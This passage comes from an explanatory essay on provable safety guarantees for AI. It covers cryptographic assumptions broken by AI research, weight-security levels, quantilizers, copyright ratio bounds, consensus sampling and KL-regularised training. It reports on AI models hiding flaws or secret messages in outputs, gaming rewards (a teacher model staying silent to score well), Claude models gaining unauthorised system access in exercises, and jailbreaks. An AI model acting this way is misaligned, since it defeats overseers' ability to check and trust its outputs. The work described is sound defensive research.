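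The standards remain unbroken in practice. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers estimated that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer. The speed-up appears as one dimension of the problem grows, and the standards keep that dimension fixed at 256. However, the panel expects improvements soon and does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

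CIRG also mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about the minimum time needed to solve a basic logic problem. The refutation has led to slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices.

The most serious and least detailed news was a joint statement on December 5, in which Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers had found flaws in widely used internet cryptography during tests of unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the quantum-resistant standards are unaffected. They did not name the affected schemes or publish their methods, but they moved up the replacement of their own cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

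Outsiders have tried to work out what is affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, who infers that the most common elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Elliptic curves are the main alternative to RSA and protect much of the web's traffic. Valsorda thinks RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. If Valsorda is right, the assumption that these curves are secure survived about four decades of study but failed within months of AI systems learning to do cryptographic research.

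Forty years without a break is good evidence that the next human team will also fail to break an assumption, but weaker evidence that a new kind of researcher will fail. The panel recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break them all, and building systems in which engineers can replace a scheme quickly. The guarantee then holds as long as at least one assumption does, which is safer than depending on a particular one.

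### Attackers described by their resources

No reduction covers a bribed employee or a compromised supplier. For such threats, security engineers describe the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, provides the best-known scale for AI. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The scale has five security levels, each tied to the rough size of the attacker's operation.

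| Level | An operation the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One skilled person working for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals working for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a state's support working for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with a leading state's full support working for years, with up to $1 billion |

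These levels are expert judgements, and nobody has proved that a level 3 system will stop ten professionals. A developer can still use the scale to decide how much to spend on guards, staff vetting and isolated networks, which a theorem about encryption would not cover.

The scale measures ability by people, time and money, and AI is making these a poorer measure. The HAWK attack took one person less than a week of working time. Its headcount and duration place it near the top of the table, and its cost places it in the third row, yet specialists had missed it for two years. The same change may be coming to intrusion, since Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during exercises, although breaking into a data centre is different from breaking a cipher on paper.

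Whether a security level still holds then depends on how the developer interprets it. Suppose a company chose level 3 because it wanted protection from criminals and did not expect a state to attack. If level 3 means "as much as ten professionals could do in several months in 2024", the system may still meet it after every criminal group has acquired a capable AI system. But more groups can now mount a level 4 operation, so the company no longer has the protection it wanted. If level 3 means "safe from criminal groups", the rating has become false, even though the company's security measures are the same. Either way, the company has to rate its system again whenever attackers' tools improve.

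AI won't give a small group everything a state has. A state can tap cables, order a supplier to cooperate, place agents in a company over many years and shield its own staff from prosecution. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. For attacks that mainly need skill and patience, however, a developer should probably plan for a small group to reach the fourth row.

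### Copies that attackers can keep

A company that re-rates its security every year can respond to better attackers as they appear. That works only if attacks that have already failed can't succeed later. Encrypted data doesn't meet this condition, because an eavesdropper who can't read a message today can store it and try again with better tools.

In Eisele's example, an application sends a design to a manufacturing partner every Friday, and each design must stay confidential for ten years. The application encrypts the design with a fresh AES key, encrypts that key with the partner's RSA key, and sends the two together. Anyone who saves the file now and obtains the partner's private key in 2033 can read the design. According to the US National Security Agency's advisory of December 2, which Tsai quotes, adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities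 become available".

If the company in this example replaces RSA in June 2027, it protects every design it sends afterwards, but not the copies others have already stored. The last design sent under RSA has to stay secret until June 2037, so the company depends on RSA for ten years after it stops using it. The same applies to governments. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order moved the US federal deadline for quantum-resistant cryptography from 2035 to 2030. If a document is encrypted with the old cryptography just before the deadline and must stay secret for 25 years, it still depends on that cryptography until 2055, instead of 2060.

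A forged signature is useful only while people still accept the signature scheme, so retiring a weak scheme in time prevents most of the harm. HAWK is a signature scheme, so its designers could withdraw it. If it had been a widely used encryption scheme, withdrawing it would not have protected messages that attackers had already intercepted.

The choice of threat model depends on what an attacker can take and keep. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can add safeguards that later attackers have to get past, so a guarantee against today's attackers may be enough if it is renewed often. For published weights, released interview transcripts or an encrypted file that a thief has already copied, the guarantee has to cover the most capable attacker who will exist while the contents can still do harm.

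How long a guarantee needs to last depends on what it protects. Health records can embarrass someone for a lifetime, which is a good reason to prefer a guarantee like differential privacy's, which holds however much computing power an attacker has. A model's weights may lose most of their value to a thief within a few years as newer models overtake them, so strong conventional encryption with a wide security margin may protect them for long enough. Instructions for making a weapon can stay dangerous for decades, and anyone who gets a model to write them can keep the text.

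## Can an AI's harm be bounded by comparison with a trusted model?

Differential privacy gets its lasting guarantee by comparing two probability distributions. Developers could similarly compare a new AI model with one they already trust.

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the trusted model gives each possible answer y the probability P(y), and the new model gives it Q(y). If Q(y) ≤ c · P(y) for every answer, then adding up the answers in any set U gives

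Q(U) ≤ c · P(U).

This is a ratio bound with the trusted model as the reference distribution. The set U could be every answer that contains a working computer virus, or every answer that is dangerous for reasons nobody discovers until 2040. The developer doesn't have to list or recognise the harms, and nothing a reader later does with an answer can change the probabilities.

If the trusted model has a one-in-a-billion chance of some harm and c is 100, the new model's chance is at most one in ten million. If the trusted model's chance is 1 percent, the bound is 100 percent, which gives no protection. The absolute risk therefore depends on both the trusted model and the prompt, and the bound offers little protection against an attacker who finds a prompt that makes the trusted model misbehave. Most of the difficulty is in finding a trusted model whose risk really is low.

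### Picking from the best of what people do

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a ratio bound to limit the damage an AI system can do when its goal leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. If the system maximises expected profit, it takes the most profitable plan it can find, however strange. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what human traders would do. It ranks the actions by expected profit and picks one at random from the best 1 percent.

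Suppose that one in a million of the traders' plans would cause a crash. The best 1 percent of a million plans is 10,000 plans, so even if the crash plan is among them, the quantilizer picks it once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times as often as the traders would. In general, picking from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely. If profit is unrelated to the risk of a crash, the risk stays at about one in a million. The 1/q limit doesn't apply to a maximiser, which picks the crash plan every time if that plan is the most profitable.

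Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. To earn as much as possible without making any action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted model, a system should give the most profitable actions the full factor of 100 and work down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one, which happens exactly at the end of the top 1 percent.

The bound also covers indirect routes to harm. A system that is designed to accept a good enough result might get it by building an unrestricted maximiser. If people would do that once in a billion times, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1 percent of human actions would do it at most once in ten million times.

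*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee on average cost also requires a limit on how much hidden good an action can do, since otherwise good effects can cancel out bad ones in the average. Suppose one in 100 of the traders' plans costs the bank's clients $1 million in a way the profit figure misses, and another one in 100 gains them $1 million that it also misses. These hidden effects average to zero, but the top 1 percent of plans by profit could consist entirely of the costly ones, and the quantilizer would then lose the clients $1 million every time.

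Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In all three, a system that maximised the score exploited the difference, and the quantilizers did better. Only one quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players, the one that used the top 1 percent in a game about making a one-legged figure hop. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was the pinball game, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

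These modest results fit a general limitation described in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about using a language model as the trusted distribution. To make a one-in-a-million idea a likely choice, a developer must let the system multiply the idea's probability by nearly a million, and the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster can then rise by the same factor. The simplest method also requires drawing about a million samples. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that optimise without a limit, not safer than the distribution they start from. The factors also multiply over a series of decisions, so a sequence of ten choices from the top 1 percent can be up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it would be for people. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

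### A reference that never saw the book

For most tasks, nobody has a distribution of actions known to be safe. Copyright is an exception, because a developer can make a safe reference model for any given book by training a model without that book. Such a model can still produce a sentence from the book by accident, but it can't have learned the text.

Language models do memorise books. According to *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026), the model Llama-3.1-70B reproduces the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim when given its first few words. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a ratio bound against such copying. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work and every prompt x, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under a safe model trained without that work. It follows that

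p(copy | x) ≤ 2^k · safe(copy | x).

The parameter k is measured in bits, so k = 10 permits a factor of 1,024. If the safe model has a chance of 2⁻³⁰⁰ of reproducing a certain page by accident, the real model's chance is at most 2⁻²⁹⁰. A user can still paste the page into the prompt and ask for a copy, but the safe model would then produce it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable because people don't hold a word processor responsible for the text its users paste into it.

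Training a separate safe model for every book would take far too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues use two models for all of them. They split the training data in half, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and train a model on each half, so for any given work at least one model was trained without it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up to add to one.

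For example, suppose two models each recite a different memorised poem half the time and otherwise write harmless text, with the same probabilities for each harmless output. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for every output removes both poems, because each poem has probability 1/2 under one model and 0 under the other. The harmless text remains, with a total probability of 1/2, so scaling the total up to 1 doubles the probability of each harmless output. No output is then more than twice as likely as under either original model, so k is 1. In general, if the smaller probabilities add up to Z, the permitted factor is 1/Z, so the bound is tighter when the two models agree more.

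This method needs no added noise, unlike differential privacy, but it protects less. A model whose weights store every book in full can satisfy the definition as long as it never outputs the books. The guarantee therefore applies only when people use the model through the developer's software, and a thief who copies the weights also gets the books stored in them.

### How a model within the bound can still copy

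In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026) proved that near access-free models can reproduce whole works verbatim for users who have never seen them. In one construction, the training method builds a lookup table alongside an ordinary model. When a prompt describes the ideas in one of the training works, the model returns that work word for word. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas, so the prompt copies nothing protected. In Cohen's example, a short description of the advice in *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* makes the model output the entire children's book.

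The two-model method does not stop this. The model that trained on the book gives it probability 1 after this prompt and gives everything else probability 0. The other model gives the book a tiny probability, say 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. The smaller of the two values is therefore zero for every text except the book, so scaling up gives the book probability 1. The theorem still holds, but the method does not guarantee the same k for every prompt, and the two models barely overlap on this one. Z is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so k is 5,000 and the bound on copying is 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ · 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is 1.

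Keeping k small on every prompt isn't enough either, because leaked information adds up across answers even when each one stays within the bound. A reference model that answers every prompt with a fair coin flip copies nothing. Another model could answer prompt 1 with the first bit of the training data, prompt 2 with the second bit, and so on. It gives the correct bit probability 1 where the reference gives it 1/2, so k is 1. A user who asks for every bit in turn gets the whole dataset. With k = 0.1, the model could return the correct bit about 53.6 percent of the time, and to recover each bit the user would have to repeat the prompt a few thousand times and take the majority answer.

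Cohen designed these models to fail and accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. There is some evidence that protection can also fail outside such constructions. Cohen discusses an attack on image models by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that used prompts of only a few words, with nothing copyrightable in them. With the original caption as the prompt, a single attempt produced an infringing image 0.40 percent of the time, and keeping the best of many attempts raised this to 13.64 percent. With optimised prompts, the figures were 8.52 and 77.36 percent. The attackers had changed the protection method in a way the original proof doesn't cover, so the results don't contradict the theorem.

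The definition also has a legal weakness. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that someone who has copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and concludes that any protection has to come from making similar outputs unlikely.

Long texts are a practical problem for these bounds. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a system that pairs a safe model with a stronger model that may have been trained on protected works. At each token (a word or part of a word), the system moves from the safe model's probabilities towards the stronger model's, within a fixed allowance. The total budget for a response is the allowance multiplied by the number of tokens, so longer responses get larger budgets. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* measures such budgets in nats, where K nats correspond to a factor of e^K. It proves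 that a budget of K nats guarantees nothing for a work whose probability under the safe model is e^(−K) or more.

Suppose the allowance is 0.5 nats per token and a protected passage has 200 tokens, so the budget is 100 nats. If the passage is hard to predict and the safe model assigns it a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰, the chance of copying is at most e⁻⁵⁰⁰. If the passage is so formulaic that the safe model assigns it a probability of e⁻⁸⁰, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. An equally formulaic passage twice as long would have the same problem, because the budget would also double.

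The paper reports that anchored decoding leaks only where its guarantee is void in this way. It also describes an alternative, selecting from several drafts written by the safe model, whose bound doesn't depend on the length of the text. With ten drafts, any text is at most ten times as likely as in a single draft. This method is similar to a quantilizer and has the same drawback, which is that the result can't be much better than the safe model's best work.

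### The clean room

Cohen proposes comparing what a user produces after as many prompts as they like, instead of single answers. In the real world, the developer trains a model on the full dataset. In an imaginary "clean room", the developer first removes one copyrighted work and everything derived from it, then trains the model and lets the same user work with it. The name comes from reverse engineering, where a team builds a compatible product from a description of the original without seeing the original.

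A user is β-blameless if their chance of copying in the clean room is at most β, whichever work the developer removes and whatever else the user knows. Copying in the clean room means producing something substantially similar to the removed work or to another work that the training data gives no access to. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user's chance of copying any copyrighted work in the real world is at most κ. The lookup table fails this test because a user who describes only a book's ideas almost never reproduces the book in the clean room but always gets it in the real world.

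Differentially private training passes the test if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. Removing a work then changes at most one item, so the real dataset and the clean-room dataset are the same or neighbouring. Everything the user does with the trained model, including any number of prompts, is post-processing. The chance of copying that particular work is therefore at most e^ε times its clean-room value, plus δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works to which the dataset gives access, and allowing for works outside it, gives

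κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, the multiplier on β is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 percent risk of copying then needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A famous novelist who wants a risk of at most one in a billion needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen gives looser values, about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which don't follow from the formula.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can reach a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, which would be just low enough for the toast but not for the novel. For a smaller project with ε = 1, 20,000 works and a β of 10⁻⁹, the risk is about 1 in 18,000.

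Summing over all N works is also too pessimistic, since a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble a Dr. Seuss character. The golden dataset is a bigger obstacle. Cohen calls building one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch "hopeless", but thinks one with tens of thousands of items, enough to adapt an existing model, is feasible though expensive. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests that the provider pay compensation if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can establish by examining the data.

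Where the conditions hold, the guarantee lasts. A golden dataset normally stays golden as new works are published, because nothing already in it can derive from a work that doesn't exist yet. The guarantee also holds whatever the user knows, now or later. But the definition protects honest users from accidental copying and doesn't limit deliberate copying.

### When nobody knows which model is safe

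A developer trying to prevent copyright infringement knows which model was trained on a given book, but a developer worried about sabotage has no such record of which models are safe. The model itself may be the attacker. It might hide flaws in the code it writes or secret messages in its images, and some of these tricks are provably undetectable from the output alone. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, show how to get a ratio bound from a group of models when at least s of them are safe but nobody knows which.

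Their algorithm runs for up to R rounds. In each round it picks one of the models at random, draws an answer from it, and asks how probable that answer is under every model in the group. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to

(the average of the s smallest probabilities) ÷ (the average of all the probabilities).

If it accepts no answer in R rounds, it abstains.

With three models and s = 2, the algorithm accepts an answer with a probability equal to the average of its two smallest probabilities divided by the average of all three. Suppose an ordinary answer has probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 percent under the three models. The two smallest average 2.5 percent and all three average 3 percent, so the algorithm accepts the answer five times out of six. Now suppose one model produces a particular piece of code with a planted flaw 30 percent of the time, and the other two would each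 produce it once in a million times. The two smallest probabilities average one in a million and all three average about 10 percent, so the algorithm accepts the code only about once in 100,000 times, without having to find the flaw.

The proof starts with a single round, in which the algorithm draws an answer y with probability equal to the average of the probabilities that all the models give y. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels this average, so the chance that the round returns y is the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. That is at most the average probability that the s safe models give y. Summing over all unsafe answers shows that the chance of a round returning one of them is at most the average risk of the safe models. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that average. The bound holds whatever the remaining models do, even if an adversary designs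 them.

Let Z be the chance that a round accepts an output. The algorithm abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. Suppose Z is 0.3, R is 10, and the safe models have an average risk of one in a million. The algorithm then abstains 0.7¹⁰ of the time, or about 2.8 percent. The theorem limits the risk to ten in a million. Kalai and colleagues' exact formula for the output distribution gives a tighter limit of (1 − 0.028) ÷ 0.3, or about 3.2, in a million.

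| Rounds (R), with Z = 0.3 | Abstains | Risk limit from the theorem, per million | Tighter risk limit, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 34% | 3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 20 | 3.3 |

With this much agreement, the extra rounds add little to the allowed risk. But if Z were 0.01, the algorithm would abstain about 90 percent of the time at R = 10. Cutting that to 5 percent would take about 300 rounds and allow about 95 times the safe models' risk.

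Z depends on how much the safe models overlap, meaning how much probability they give to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that if two safe models out of three overlap by at least 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, however the third behaves. But for long texts the overlap may shrink exponentially with length, because two safe models will phrase the same answer differently. The method suits yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other constrained answers better than it suits essays.

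Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images. One of three sources hid a 20-digit credit card number in pictures that looked normal, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one over 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 percent. The test was also easy, because the two safe sources were the same image model and so overlapped completely, and the hostile source was not designed to evade the method.

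The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that a hostile model can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information through an answer, about 3.5 bits at R = 10. The card number had 67 bits, so after 20 answers the bound would no longer rule out a complete leak. The guarantee also requires the safe models to be safe on the given prompt. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s of the n models to exploit it. But some jailbreaks work on many models at once, so they can make the "safe" models unsafe too. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks.

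A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025), argues that the algorithm abstains too often to be useful. Its version always answers. If all R rounds fail, it returns one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. This adds (1 − Z)^R · ρ to the risk, where ρ is the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with R. In the example above, however, a ρ of 1 percent would add 280 in a million to a risk of at most ten in a million.

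The paper's experiments support this concern. On average, the original algorithm returned an answer from a safe model 13 percent of the time and abstained 76 percent of the time, so about 12 percent of runs ended with an answer from an unsafe model. The new version never abstained, and about 23 percent of its answers came from unsafe models. An unsafe model's answer isn't necessarily harmful, and when a user does get an answer, it is more likely to come from a safe model under the new version. But abstention is still worthwhile for a developer who would rather get no answer than risk sabotage.

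### When the reference is only an imitation

Suppose a developer trusts a group of people instead of a model. Nobody can write down the exact probability of everything those people might do, so the developer trains a model to imitate them and keeps the new system close to the imitation. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard practice for the leading language models of the time. A company first trains a base model to predict human text, then trains it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. During the second stage, a penalty keeps it close to the base model.

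The penalty usually limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an output, averaged over the new model's outputs. A limit on this average is weaker than a ratio bound. Suppose the base model does something disastrous one time in a million. A ratio bound of 1 nat would hold the new model to about 2.7 times in a million, but a KL limit of 1 nat would let it reach about 9.5 percent, provided that its other behaviour hardly changed. Like a strict ratio bound, though, a KL limit prevents the new model from doing anything that is impossible for the base model.

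An imitator rarely rules out any action completely, though. Suppose the trusted people never delete their employer's backups, but the imitator does so with probability 0.5 percent because it can't be certain that they never would. The imitator is still very close to the people by the measure its training uses. A new system that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two systems can both be close to a third without being close to each other.

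Using a ratio bound instead wouldn't solve this problem. Training teaches the imitator to assign high probability to what people do, but does much less to ensure that it assigns low probability to what they would never do. After 10,000 human decisions without sabotage, an imitator might reasonably assign sabotage a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer that picked from the top 1 percent of the imitator's actions could raise that to 1 in 100.

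Situations that have never come up before make this worse. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program as an explanation of what it has observed and favours shorter programs. One program predicts that people will act as they always have. Another predicts the same until some event E occurs, after which people do whatever earns the most reward. If E has never occurred, past data fit both programs equally well. The second program is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to give it some weight.

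A system under a KL limit can exploit this. Once E occurs, it can switch to pursuing reward despite almost any harm to its operators, and the total KL divergence is at most about the length of the extra code. That bound depends on how simple the event and the goal are, not on how careful the people were. More training data hardly helps, because although it rules out the simplest triggers, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody could run, so it doesn't show that real language models behave this way.

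Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which Mixtral, a language model, played a student in a written conversation. A second system, trained from the same base model, played the teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher's total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. The trained teachers often said nothing. When the student was silent too, the scoring program counted the empty reply as neutral and gave half the maximum reward.

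A teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the base model itself expected the silence to continue, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher's behaviour could be roughly 22,000 times as likely as under the base model. The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". The teacher's behaviour was therefore probably further from that of real people than from the base model's imitation of them. A separate language model judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89 percent of comparisons.

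The silent teacher put no one in danger, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. But the result bears on how developers set limits on divergence. When the same divergence budget was spread over a longer conversation, the share of silent replies stayed the same or rose, even though the divergence per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting the total divergence instead of the average per token.

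They also propose a different imitator that is pessimistic about what people would do. It keeps every explanation that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. The two-model method for copyright does the same with models trained on two halves of the data, but this imitator doesn't scale the probabilities back up afterward. They therefore add up to less than one wherever the explanations disagree, and with the remaining probability the system stops and asks a person for help.

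If the imitator's explanations include the true description of the trusted people, it never gives an action more probability than they would. An AI kept within a KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the people, even in new situations, and can't do anything they would never do. A developer can make the chance of missing the true description as small as they like by keeping more explanations, but the imitator then asks for help more often. In theory, these requests become rarer over time.

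Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of several trained models might approximate it, with each model representing one plausible explanation. But if every model makes the same mistake about what people would do, the lowest probability any of them assigns is wrong too. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where the outcome could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the explanations that matter.

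## Can the help an attacker gets from an AI's answers be bounded?

A ratio bound limits the chance that a model gives a dangerous answer, but an attacker may not need a dangerous answer. Many dangerous projects consist of steps that students, nurses and chemists ask about every day. A trusted model would answer those questions, so a new model that stays close to it gives the attacker the same help.

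*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to force a forbidden output, typically by jailbreaking the model, and a developer can tell whether the attack worked by checking the output against a set of forbidden ones. An inferential adversary tries to learn something forbidden from outputs that are all permitted. Whether this second attack works depends on what the attacker believes afterwards, which a filter can't judge by checking replies one at a time. In the paper's tests on multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, harmless-looking answers could together supply restricted knowledge. The paper compares filtering replies to deleting names from a database, which fails to protect privacy for a similar reason.

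### Measuring what an attacker learns

Suppose a forbidden question has one correct answer. The attacker gives that answer probability p before using the model and p′ afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the impermissible information leakage as

p′ · log₂(p′ / p),

which base-2 logarithms express in bits. An attacker who starts with no idea which of four options is right (p = 0.25) and ends up certain (p′ = 1) has gained 2 bits. The factor p′ in front gives more weight to knowledge that the attacker is confident enough to use. Going from 10 to 90 percent and going from 0.1 to 0.9 percent are both ninefold increases, but the first leaks about 2.9 bits and the second about 0.03.

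Because a model's replies vary at random, the guarantee limits an average. A system provides (k, ε)-information censorship if, for every choice of k questions and every attacker in a stated class Φ of prior beliefs,

E[leakage] ≤ ε.

If a question has several forbidden answers, the leakage is the sum over all of them. Here ε is a number of bits, not the exponent in differential privacy's e^ε.

As with differential privacy, no later computation on the replies can raise the leakage for an attacker in Φ. But differential privacy covers every attacker, while information censorship covers only those in Φ, because how much a reply helps depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who has worked out a whole process except for the choice among four common solvents may gain 2 bits from a reply that would be useless to a beginner. A future attacker with a better AI system may notice connections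 between replies that nobody sees today. In this framework, that attacker has different prior beliefs, and if those are outside Φ, the bound doesn't apply.

The developer can't solve this by putting every possible belief into Φ, because an attacker could hold an encrypted recipe whose key is the answer to a harmless question. That answer would leak the entire recipe. Information censorship compares what someone knows before and after an answer, so it faces the same obstacle Dwork found for Dalenius's standard.

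### What the limit costs honest users

Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response to enforce the limit. Their mechanism returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise. An ordinary refusal can be informative, since it suggests that the question was close to something dangerous. An empty answer from this mechanism teaches the attacker nothing, because chance alone decides when to send it. The average leakage is therefore t times the leakage of the real answer, and the developer sets

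t = ε ÷ (leakage of the worst answer),

or t = 1 if even the worst answer is within the limit.

If the worst answer leaks 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, the probability t of a real answer is 5 percent. Wherever the mechanism applies, honest users then get an empty reply 95 percent of the time and lose that share of the model's value. If the same limit has to cover 20 questions together, t falls to 0.25 percent.

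Even then, an attacker who asks once has a 5 percent chance of getting the real answer in full. That is a large risk for instructions that could kill thousands of people, even though the average is only 0.1 bits.

A developer could apply the mechanism only to sensitive topics, so that it doesn't affect people asking for recipes. Someone would then have to decide which questions are sensitive and how much the best-informed attacker in Φ could learn from the worst answer. A data holder who publishes a count knows exactly how much one record can change it, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much an attacker could learn from an answer about chemistry.

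Other mechanisms may waste less, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for all of them. An honest user can learn at most the sum of three amounts:

- the permitted leakage, ε
- whatever would remain uncertain about the user's question if the answer to a forbidden question were known
- whatever the reply teaches attackers about permitted answers.

For a cook, the second amount is large because knowing how to make a weapon doesn't help anyone make soup. The limit therefore has no effect. A vaccine researcher may need the answer to the forbidden question itself. The second amount is then zero, and if attackers learn nothing about permitted answers from the reply, the researcher can learn no more than ε.

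### Advice that helps only the defender

This mechanism only decides whether to send an answer the model has already written. A more capable AI might instead write answers that help honest people and are useless to attackers. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) first tried this informally with Claude Opus 5.5 in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. The model refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely target, it listed behaviour to watch for, with examples that a bully could copy. When the user asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person, the model said this was impossible, then offered advice for targets, such as keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague.

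To find out whether the trade-off is fundamental, Mattsson and colleagues model a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI without that limitation publishes advice. They prove that three conditions can't all hold:

- In every game, the advice is enough for the defender to work out her best strategy.
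- In at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to work out his.
- The AI ignores who is asking, so both players get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

If an attacker can't succeed without the AI's help, the AI can meet any two of three goals: helping the defender, giving everyone the same answers, and keeping the attacker from succeeding. Advising the defender privately means that not everyone gets the same answers. Advising everyone could let the attacker succeed, and saying nothing leaves the defender without help.

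A small game shows why the advice gives so much away. Each night a guard watches one of two doors and a thief tries one. Door 1 has $3 million behind it and door 2 has $1 million, and the thief gets the money behind the door he tries if the guard is at the other one. The guard's best strategy is to choose at random each night, with a 75% chance of watching door 1. The average loss is then $750,000 a night, whichever door the thief tries.

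Suppose the AI publishes this strategy. The thief sees that both doors are equally good against it, so his best strategy uses both. He needs the proportions that make the guard's two choices equally good. If he tries door 1 with probability q, the guard loses an average of (1 − q) million by watching door 1 and 3q million by watching door 2. These losses are equal when q = 1/4.

With two doors, the thief could have worked this out alone. With thousands of options on each side, the hard part is finding which ones belong in the mix, and the defender's best strategy reveals that. The attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations, which has a single solution in almost every such game. Computer scientists believe this is easier than finding the strategy from scratch, but nobody has proved it. If they are wrong, the attacker could have found the strategy without the advice.

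The theorem is about what the attacker can work out, not how much the defender loses. A guard who follows the published advice loses no more than $750,000 a night on average, however much the thief knows. The thief's new knowledge matters more to guards who never saw the advice, because his strategy earns him at least that amount on average against any of them. The victims of a weapon often haven't seen such advice either, or have no defence to choose at all.

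Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because helpfulness and harm have exact definitions there, but they don't think most real interactions are like this. They also assume equal access, meaning the attacker can make any request the defender can and can compute at least as much. Their first condition, perfect help in every game, is also demanding. An AI that helped the defender slightly less might help the attacker much less.

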